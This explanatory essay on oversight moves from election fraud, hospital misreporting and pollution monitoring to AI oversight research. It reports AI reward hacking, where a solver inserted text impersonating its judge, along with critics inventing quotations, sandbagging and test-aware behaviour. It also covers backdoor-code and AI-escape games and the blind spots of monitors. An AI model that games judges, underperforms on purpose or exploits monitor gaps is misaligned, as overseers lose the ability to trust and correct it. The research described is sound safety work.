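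Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered voters rose by about 26% in an average area. The rise was 3.5 percentage points smaller in areas with observers than in unobserved areas of the same constituency. But registrations in an area rose by an extra 2.7 points for each observed area within 5 kilometres. More careful or slower officials could explain the smaller rise in observed areas, but not the extra rise nearby. Party agents had vans and phones, so they could easily take their supporters to the next centre.

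Observers may also have discouraged false registration more widely. In constituencies with observers, registration in areas with no observer nearby grew about 4 points less than in constituencies without observers, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. The average unobserved area had 0.84 observed areas within 5 kilometres, and displacement from them would add back about 2.3 of those 4 points. Displacement may therefore have cancelled more than half of the wider benefit.

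Later evidence from Ghana is more favourable to observers. *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary by EGAP, a network of political scientists, describes an experiment in which overvoting rose by only 13% at unobserved polling stations in districts with many observers. Fraud fell overall. In competitive districts it fell even at stations without observers, but in the strongholds of the two main parties much of it moved to those stations. *Electoral fraud or violence*, a study of the 2012 elections, also finds that parties relocated fraud in areas where one party dominated, and attributes this to their local networks. In competitive areas they relocated violence, which takes less organisation.

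### False reports that an audit can't detect

German hospitals receive more money for treating very small newborns, and the payment jumps at eight birth-weight thresholds. *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* estimates that hospitals understated the weights of at least 12,000 premature babies after this system began, and gained more than €100 million. Hospitals understated weights more often when it paid more, but also when the baby was in worse health for its weight and would probably cost more to treat.

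*Dishonesty in healthcare practice* (Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen, 2018) reports that random audits reduced false reporting in the laboratory game about newborns' weights, but that dishonest choices an audit couldn't identify as fraudulent increased at the same time. In a real hospital, a midwife might weigh a restless baby twice and write down the lower reading. An auditor who found that number in the file would have no grounds for calling it false.

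Total dishonesty still fell, so the audits were worthwhile. But an auditor who counted only the fraud she could detect would overestimate how much honesty had improved. The German banks similarly understated the risk of new borrowers but not of existing ones.

### When control costs goodwill

Agents may also respond to control by doing less of what they can't be forced to do. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, an agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received twice the amount given. Before the agent decided, the principal could let the agent choose freely or require a minimum gift.

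When the principal could require agents to give at least 10 points, they gave an average of 17.5 if she did and 23 if she left the choice to them. The requirement stopped selfish agents from giving nothing, but many others gave less than they would have given freely, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 5, the averages were about 12 and 25. With a minimum of 20, imposing the requirement made little difference.

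In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants. The results largely confirmed that control has a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit of preventing very low gifts. In a 2020 study, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that control worked better when people played over the internet than in a laboratory. The original result therefore seems to be real but unusually large.

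The experiment is also only indirect evidence about monitoring, because the principal restricted the agent rather than watching him. Its result matters most where an overseer depends on the agent's goodwill for work she can't judge. In the multitask model, a fixed wage works because the agent does some of that work willingly, so an overseer who offends him may lose that work.

### Why a capability gap makes this worse

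Suppose an agent can cheat in ten equally profitable ways, and the monitor understands the work well enough to check for three of them. If the agent doesn't know which three and picks at random, the monitor catches him 30% of the time. If he does know, it never catches him. With a gain of 10 from cheating and a penalty of 100 for being caught, the agent who doesn't know loses 20 on average by cheating, so he behaves honestly, whereas the one who does know cheats every time.

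An agent who knows the work better than his overseer is more likely to be the second kind. He needs to find only one method that she won't notice, but she needs to anticipate all of them. He can often work out her methods from the questions she asks, while she may not know enough to guess how he will respond to a new rule. (AI models that can tell a test from real use have a similar advantage.)

In the field studies, agents changed their behaviour more where they were better able to. Parties moved more fraud where they had strong local networks, and pollution gaps were larger where factories had spare capacity. The EPA, by contrast, had little ability to look for gaps in the data it received. Local agencies generally have to supply only 75% of scheduled readings and can explain missing ones with a code. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff picked about 20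 data points for detailed review. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

Better monitoring equipment can help the agent. A continuous air monitor leaves no unwatched days, but a polluter that can see its readings knows when to cut back. In 2017, Texas supplied a company with air readings at five-minute intervals. According to a news report that the Inspector General cites, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

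### Random timing

The obvious way to stop agents from preparing for inspections is to make the dates random and secret. A factory that knows it is inspected every sixth day can keep a clean record by cutting production about 61 days a year. If it couldn't predict the dates, it would have to cut production every day to produce the same record.

But some people have to know the dates, because technicians visit the older monitors to change their filters. Zou points out that random visits at short notice would be hard to organise. A random calendar set in advance would be easier, but local governments would know it, and they may be the ones coordinating the response to monitoring. In December 2024, the EPA stopped publishing its calendar after the Inspector General raised the problem, but state and local agencies still receive it.

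Surprise inspections also achieve little if the agent can react when the inspector appears. The Ghanaian observers came unannounced, but party agents moved elsewhere when they arrived. Surprise inspections work much better when misconduct leaves traces that the agent can't remove in time. For example, once engineers arrive to dig up a road, a village official can't replace the rock that is missing from it.

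An overseer can remove an agent's incentive to leave gaps in the data. In an interview with Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Zou describes a rule from the Acid Rain Program, the EPA's trading scheme for power-plant emissions. If a plant supplies too few readings, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent value. The plant then gains nothing by switching off a monitor when emissions are high, and the EPA doesn't have to find out why readings are missing.

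### Hidden criteria

An overseer can also keep secret what she will check. In 2018, Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this for an agent who has two tasks and knows better than the overseer which one is easier for him. If he knows how she will weight the tasks, he can exploit this. If he doesn't know and dislikes risk, he protects himself by working on both.

An agent dislikes not knowing which task will be rewarded, so the principal has to pay him more. Ederer and colleagues found that secrecy is most useful when the principal badly needs both tasks done and the agent has only a weak preference between them. The method also requires the principal to be able to measure both tasks. A clinic could keep its doctor guessing about whether it will reward hours with patients or punctuality, but it can't credibly threaten to assess her reading of test results if nobody there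 can judge it.

Secret monitoring criteria become less effective as agents learn from each penalty what the overseer was looking for. She then needs new criteria, and will run out of them sooner if she barely understands the work. Secrecy also hurts honest agents, who can't tell what she wants from them.

### Broader but coarser measures

The third response is to measure more of the work, less precisely. Zou's satellite data, for example, cover squares 10 kilometres wide and describe the whole column of air at one moment in the morning, so they are a poor substitute for a monitor on the ground. But they cover unmonitored days as well as monitored ones, which was enough to reveal the gap between the two.

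A coarse measure is less suitable for deciding whom to punish because it also picks up things the agent doesn't control, such as smoke from the next county. The Inspector General recommended using satellite-based estimates to flag suspicious sites for people to investigate. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool for fine particles by the end of January 2026.

The satellite data were also informative because nobody had a reason to distort them. If penalties depended on the 10:30 reading, some factories could start their dirtiest work at 11:00. Using the data only to decide where to send inspectors would weaken that incentive, but a factory that feared inspection would still have some reason to wait until the satellite had passed.

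## How well do weaker AI systems judge stronger ones?

Polluters and party agents exploited gaps in what their overseers watched. An AI system judged by a weaker model may also be able to exploit gaps in what the judge understands. Developers already train language models by having another model grade their answers, and they could use each generation of models to grade the next. The grader's weakness hardly matters when software can check the answer, as it can for a matrix product, but it matters much more for a research plan or a summary of a long document, which no software can check reliably.

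### Elo ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between overseer and overseen with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. If their ratings are G and H, the Guard's expected chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

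Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on games between all pairs of models. They then compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating, g, in three stages. Below some level g₁, the model can't really play, so its game rating stays at a floor, E₁. Above a higher level g₂, it already plays as well as possible, so its rating stays at a ceiling. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

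E = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

The slope α is how many points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. A simple counting game illustrates the ceiling. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must leave the total at 17, 18, 19 or 20, from which 21 is within reach. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. Once a model has worked this out, more intelligence doesn't help. The models' ratings in this game roughly followed the three stages.

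The main study used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

- In debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who has to pick the right answer after three rounds.
- In Mafia, a party game, one of six players secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates another player each night. The five villagers are the Guards, and they try to identify the culprit and vote that player out.
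- In backdoor code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result for one secret input. The Guard reads the program and decides whether it contains a backdoor.
- In the wargame, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

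### Chains of overseers

A developer could try to oversee a much stronger model in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Economists' chains of monitors usually link people of similar ability, but in this chain each model is more capable than its overseer. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole chain works.

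Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to either side's skill at the game, and the target model is 800 points above the first Guard. Suppose also that the game favours Guards by 400 points, so a Guard usually beats a Houdini of the same general ability. In a single step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. In four steps of 200 points each, every Guard is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time. But if the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps only 0.3%. When general ability helps both sides equally, a chain is therefore worth building only if the game already favours the overseer.

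The table gives the estimated success rates for a target 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Better judges, but no better debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps the villagers more than the Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Helps the Houdini more than the Guard | 10.0% |
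| Wargame | Better Guards, but hardly any better Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is mostly an artefact of the scoring, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Judges also improved with general ability, which is more encouraging. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions didn't get harder as the debaters got stronger, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers.

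The wargame's slopes are similar to those in debate, so its low success rate shows that the two sides' starting levels also matter. In backdoor code, the Houdini's slope is steep because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. A working backdoor by a strong model was no harder to spot than one by a weak model. The Guards also reviewed only programs with working backdoors, so the game measured their hit rate but not their false alarm rate.

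The 14 models had general ratings from 1103, for a small version of Llama 3.2, to 1377, for ChatGPT-4o. With a range of only 274 points, no Guard in the experiments faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The estimates rest on three assumptions: that the straight lines continue beyond the range tested, that the steps are independent, and that a model which has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next. The games don't test the last assumption, and a model that loses a round of Mafia could still be dishonest as an overseer.

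### A judge who can't read the article

Older experiments on debate made the judge weaker by withholding information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared this approach with using less capable judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued over nine sets of two-choice questions. The judges were three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

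In three of the nine sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. They quoted passages from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Judges were right more often after a debate than when they answered alone without the article, and more often still when they could read the article themselves.

In the other sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge and debaters had the same information, and debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

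Debate beat consultancy in every set. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

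The comparison is fairer when the consultant chooses its own answer, as a model normally would. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were then as easily convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### A judge who can read everything

Debate can solve the problem of access when a judge hasn't seen an article, because the debaters can present the decisive passage and the judge can understand it. Success in that setting doesn't show that debate would help a judge who has the whole text but can't understand it, such as one who can't follow the mathematics.

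Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a stronger model attempt 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was right. The judge had full access to the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the solver also argued for its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and was free to agree or disagree.

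The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic (points) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7 to +14 | 99% → 98% |
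| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +16 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. For a monitor, this corresponds to a higher hit rate at roughly the same false-alarm rate.

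Elasky and colleagues found that in these pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. These differences may explain the results, but five pairs are too few to confirm this. The two differences also occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic or a judge that checks claims would be enough alone.

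Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but the critic helped it a lot. Debate can therefore help a much less capable judge, at least when the critic's objection is easy to check. A critic can show that a proposed puzzle rule fails on one of the examples, or give an input that makes a program go wrong, and the judge can confirm this without finding the right solution. But an objection to a medical diagnosis or a research plan may be as hard to judge as the original claim.

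Results from experiments that withhold a text from the judge carry over best to cases where the judge has access to everything but can't read it all. Models that review long records of an agent's actions are often in this position. In a million-line program, a critic who points to the faulty line is useful for the same reason as a debater who quotes the hidden article. The results carry over poorly when the judge reads the right line and still can't see what is wrong with it. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier reading experiments, too, the advantage of debate shrank when judges could see the passage.

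### Training against a weak judge

A judge's errors matter more when a developer uses its verdicts for training, because the stronger model is then rewarded for finding them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. Its reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw the problem and the written solution but not the solver's private reasoning or the correct answer. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

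When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to fool it by inserting passages into its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, the solver did this about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge favoured the solver less. The judge's accuracy held up for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks. On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

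Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored much of the lost performance. Extra rounds had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but those models weren't learning from the verdicts, and their judges could reason normally.

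The critic also needed a length limit of up to 150 words. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers think that players trained through debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them.

In another test, the critic was trained with the correct answers. It learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. So a weak judge can be a bottleneck even when an honest expert is available.

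The judge in this study was only modestly weaker than the solver. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the solver started slightly below that. The two models also had similar designs and training, which may not be true of a human judging a far more capable AI system.

### People who defer to the model

Human judges pose a different problem, because they may assume that the AI system is probably right before they examine its answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants in the second study that the AI's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In both studies, 75% of the answers were correct.

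In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of them also saw the model argue for both possible answers. This did not significantly change the overall improvement in accuracy, but it helped people when the model's original answer was wrong.

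The second study gave judges more time and outside evidence. After reading GPT-4's answers, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes on online research for each of 48 questions. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%.

Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a reader who verifies several of them may trust the conclusion too much.

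Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that people judge better without AI, but the result is a reason to let overseers form a view before they see the model's answer. Even this may not be enough if they can guess what the model would say. For example, an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe can easily guess that it will claim to be.

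Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2022, when people working with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Successful participants may often have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

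### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who often started with the wrong belief. The study had 507 participants in five groups. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text to quote from. A participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again.

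People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a group that questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but people who start below 50% would also improve if they forgot their first answer and guessed. With about 100 people per group, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point difference between the groups could be chance. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

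Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they were a poor substitute for a judge who knows less than the debaters.

Carro and colleagues put false beliefs in the AI judges' instructions so that the judges would start out mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrected itself in some cases, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a model told to believe something false may be following instructions when it ignores the evidence, so it is a doubtful stand-in for a person who is honestly mistaken.

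Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from different models, but didn't improve it among seven copies of Sonnet 4, probably because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes.

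### How current the evidence is

Some of these models are now old. Recchia and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. By 2026, Carro and colleagues were using GPT-4o as one of the weaker judges. Performance can also improve a lot from one version to the next. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the logic puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 61%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since announced stronger models than any in these studies.

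AI judges improve along with the models they judge, so results that depend on the capability gap between them may go out of date slowly. Human judges don't improve at the same rate. An overseer who always agreed with the models in Recchia and colleagues' studies would have been right 75% of the time. If a newer model is right 99% of the time, an overseer who always agrees with it will also be right 99% of the time but will catch none of its errors. To find out whether people can oversee such a model, researchers will need to measure how often people catch its errors.

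## What do AI monitors catch and miss when they review an agent's record?

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments for a company may take thousands of actions while nobody is watching. Another model can later read the record of the agent's commands and messages, which often includes its written reasoning. Monitoring this way is harder than judging a debate, because nobody tells the monitor which claim is in dispute. The monitor has to work out whether anything in the record is misconduct, often without knowing what form the misconduct would take.

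### From flag to decision

Usually, a model flags suspicious records, people review the flags, and someone decides what to do about them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer process, with four automated layers before the human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the first three work.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with activation probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in the agent's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from these probes to miss less. A reviewer model then looks through the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can check what the task was for, read the rest of the record and run code in an isolated environment. The later layers use more computing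 power per case, so OpenAI saves them for records that seem to need them.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes cleared, which helps show what the probes miss. If the reviewer found 3 real problems in that sample, there would probably be about 60 in everything the probes had cleared. But the sample can't reveal problems that the reviewer doesn't recognise either. Training runs for the company's most advanced models and the work of its internal coding agents go straight to the reviewer.

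The reviewer in this process doesn't have to be weaker than the agent, though in trusted monitoring it usually is. In an early test published in January 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that detection fell as the agent's ability rose relative to the monitor's.

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors by writing synthetic attacks, which are records containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and counting how many the monitors flag. GovAI points out that this count is a poor measure of the process as a whole. Later filters can discard a flagged record, but Anthropic publishes only the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, not the share that reaches a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

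Monitoring can lose attacks at each step, and these losses compound. Suppose that monitoring covers 90% of the agents' work, the monitor flags 80% of the attacks in that work, later filters keep 75% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. Only about 49% of attacks then reach someone who can act on them, even though the company could truthfully publish a hit rate of 80%. GovAI wants companies to report the rate at each step and to measure it with synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, since otherwise the rates mean little.

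### What a single record can show

Some misconduct leaves no trace in the record. Suppose an assistant holds the data of many customers, and one of them asks for the delivery address on her account. If the assistant replies with somebody else's address, it has leaked private data. But a monitor that sees only the request and the reply can't tell, because nothing in them shows whose address it is. Detecting the leak requires comparing the assistant's answers to her question before and after changing another customer's data. If the answer changes, the assistant is mixing up the customers' data.

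Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, worked out how well a monitor can do with only one such record. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misconduct that the monitor flags and the share of proper conduct that it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. For any monitor that sees a single record:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far the records of good and bad conduct differ. It is 0 if both kinds of conduct produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. To see how it works, suppose that records come in three kinds, with these invented frequencies:

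| How the record looks | Proper conduct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 40% |
| Odd | 25% | 30% |
| Alarming | 5% | 30% |

A monitor that flags only the alarming records has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a difference of 25 points. One that also flags the odd records has rates of 60% and 30%, a difference of 30 points. No other choice of records gives a larger difference, so TV is 0.3, and the highest possible balanced accuracy is 65%. The general rule holds because every monitor flags some set of records, and TV is by definition the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any set can give.

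The inequality is a standard result in statistics, as Xu acknowledges, but it also limits deterrence. Misconduct has no net benefit for the agent when p(h − f)F is at least G, and for a monitor that sees one record, h − f can't exceed TV. If TV is below G/F, such a monitor can't deter the agent, however capable the monitor is and however often it checks.

Xu then divides a monitor's errors into three parts:

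1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TVₖ) + (½ + ½TVₖ − BA)

BA is the monitor's balanced accuracy. TVₖ is the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any monitor could achieve with the knowledge available to it. The first term is irreducible error, which no monitor can avoid because the record doesn't contain the answer. The second is error from missing knowledge, where the record contains a clue that the monitor cannot recognise. The third is error in use, where the monitor could have recognised the clue but didn't.

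If TV is 0.8, TVₖ is 0.5 and the monitor scores 65%, its 35% error consists of 10 percentage points that are irreducible, 15 from missing knowledge and 10 from poor use of knowledge. The irreducible error is a problem of access, which a better record would address. The other two are problems of understanding with different remedies. A monitor that lacks information about what a customer's address should look like needs that information, while one that has the information but doesn't check the address may only need an instruction to do so.

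### Clues that monitors overlooked

To measure these errors, Xu needed records whose TV was known exactly. The study uses 40 kinds of personal data, each with a pool of four interchangeable values. For each record, the software draws two different values from a pool and flips a coin to decide which belongs to the customer. An honest reply gives her own value and a leak gives the other. Because this choice is random, the reply carries no information about whether it is a leak, and TV is 0.

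Xu then made some leaks visible by taking the wrong value from a different pool. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that her delivery address is "O+", a blood type. If this happens in 40% of leaks, TV is 0.4. If it happens in all of them, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible.

Nine language models acting as monitors scored about 50% when TV was 0, which was the highest score possible. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%. Some of the more capable models were among the worst because they almost always gave the same verdict.

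Unlike the models, the program had the lists of values, but Xu argues that this hardly matters here because all of these models can distinguish a blood type from an address. In a control experiment, the only clue was that leaks always showed one particular value from the correct pool. A monitor could recognise that value only with information about how the software had chosen it. The models averaged 49.8%, and the whole shortfall came from lacking that information.

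In the main experiment, most of the shortfall disappeared when the instructions included one extra sentence, a question about whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. The average across the seven models that took both versions of the test rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the extra sentence made no real difference, as the theory requires. Xu can't explain the remaining 16 points, which may be due to the models' limited ability.

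The result is encouraging for an overseer who knows what to look for. But the extra sentence almost described the leak, and an overseer less expert than the agent often can't say in advance what misconduct to look for.

The evidence is also thin. Xu wrote the preprint alone, and all its model calls cost about $6. The task is artificial, and nothing in it tries to avoid detection. The models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind those available in late 2026. Xu found no clear link between a model's general ability and its shortfall, but nine data points can't rule out a moderate one. If one sentence can raise the average by 25 points, other wordings might change it again.

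An earlier version of the study contained a mistake that AI reviewers had missed. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two advanced models certified that none of the 40 pairs revealed which value had been leaked. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared this way, a pattern that a simple statistical test detected. Correcting the mistake overturned three findings, including a claim that one model could not be helped.

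### Running the task again

When the record doesn't contain the answer, the overseer can produce a second record. Xu reran the same request through the system with another customer's data changed, and gave monitors both replies. Some monitors also received an explicit rule for comparing them. The table shows average balanced accuracy for cases where a single record doesn't contain the answer.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With the rule |
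|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagining the second run) |
| One record and an actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the customer's true data (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

It didn't help to ask a monitor to imagine the second run. The value it imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time, while a random guess from the pool of four would have matched 25% of the time. The monitor usually repeated the value it had already seen.

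Xu also let monitors answer "cannot verify" to questions that nobody could have answered, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time. The smallest model approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the honest replies.

The method worked less well on sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. The second run repeated the question with the asker taking the opposite view. Monitors with both runs and the rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and one that had done very well on leaks did no better than guessing. A monitor that works on one kind of misconduct therefore may not work on another.

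Language models also rarely word an answer the same way twice, so the overseer has to decide which differences to treat as leaks. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told them to treat any difference as a leak, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks but also flagged 75.7% of honest replies.

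Xu's theory suggests that this conflict gets worse as replies get richer. Suppose a reply has 20 parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part changes innocently between runs 10% of the time. An overseer does best by comparing nine or ten parts and ignoring the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 59%. If innocent changes happen only 1% of the time, comparing all 20 parts gives 91%. One way to reduce innocent changes is to compare the meaning of each part instead of its wording.

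The overseer also has to be able to repeat the run without causing harm. An agent can safely ask for an address again, but repeating a payment would send the money twice. To rerun such tasks, the overseer would need a realistic copy of the system in which the agent's actions have no outside effect.

### Agents that recognise a test

A developer also needs a realistic copy to test an agent, and the agent may notice that it is in one. A model with this ability, called evaluation awareness, can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. It can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so that the developer underestimates it.

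Xu points out that such behaviour is a difference between a run in which the model believes it is being observed and one in which it doesn't, so a monitor reading a single test may see only good conduct. Xu didn't test this, and treats the comparison with leaked data as an analogy.

More runs would help, but the number needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. If a model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise, an overseer needs about 100 runs of each kind to detect the difference, ignoring constant factors. If the difference is 1 percentage point, she needs about 10,000. She also has to arrange runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises those as tests too, it will behave equally well in both kinds of run, and she will wrongly conclude that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it suspects a test.

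A developer can avoid this problem by testing the monitor on old records, because the agent has already acted. But those tests can measure only how the monitor handles misconduct that somebody has already found or invented.

### Long records and the agent's own report

Records of real coding work often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models read text. Even recent models miss dangerous actions more often in records this long than in short ones. Checking at intervals helps because an action is still recent when the monitor reviews it. OpenAI's reviewer checks its coding agents and most advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

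Longer records hurt some monitors but not others. When Xu lengthened the records from 2 to 64 turns, five of seven models with a second run and a comparison rule did as well as before or better, while the other two lost up to 39 points. A developer who looked only at the average would see a gentle decline, which none of the models showed.

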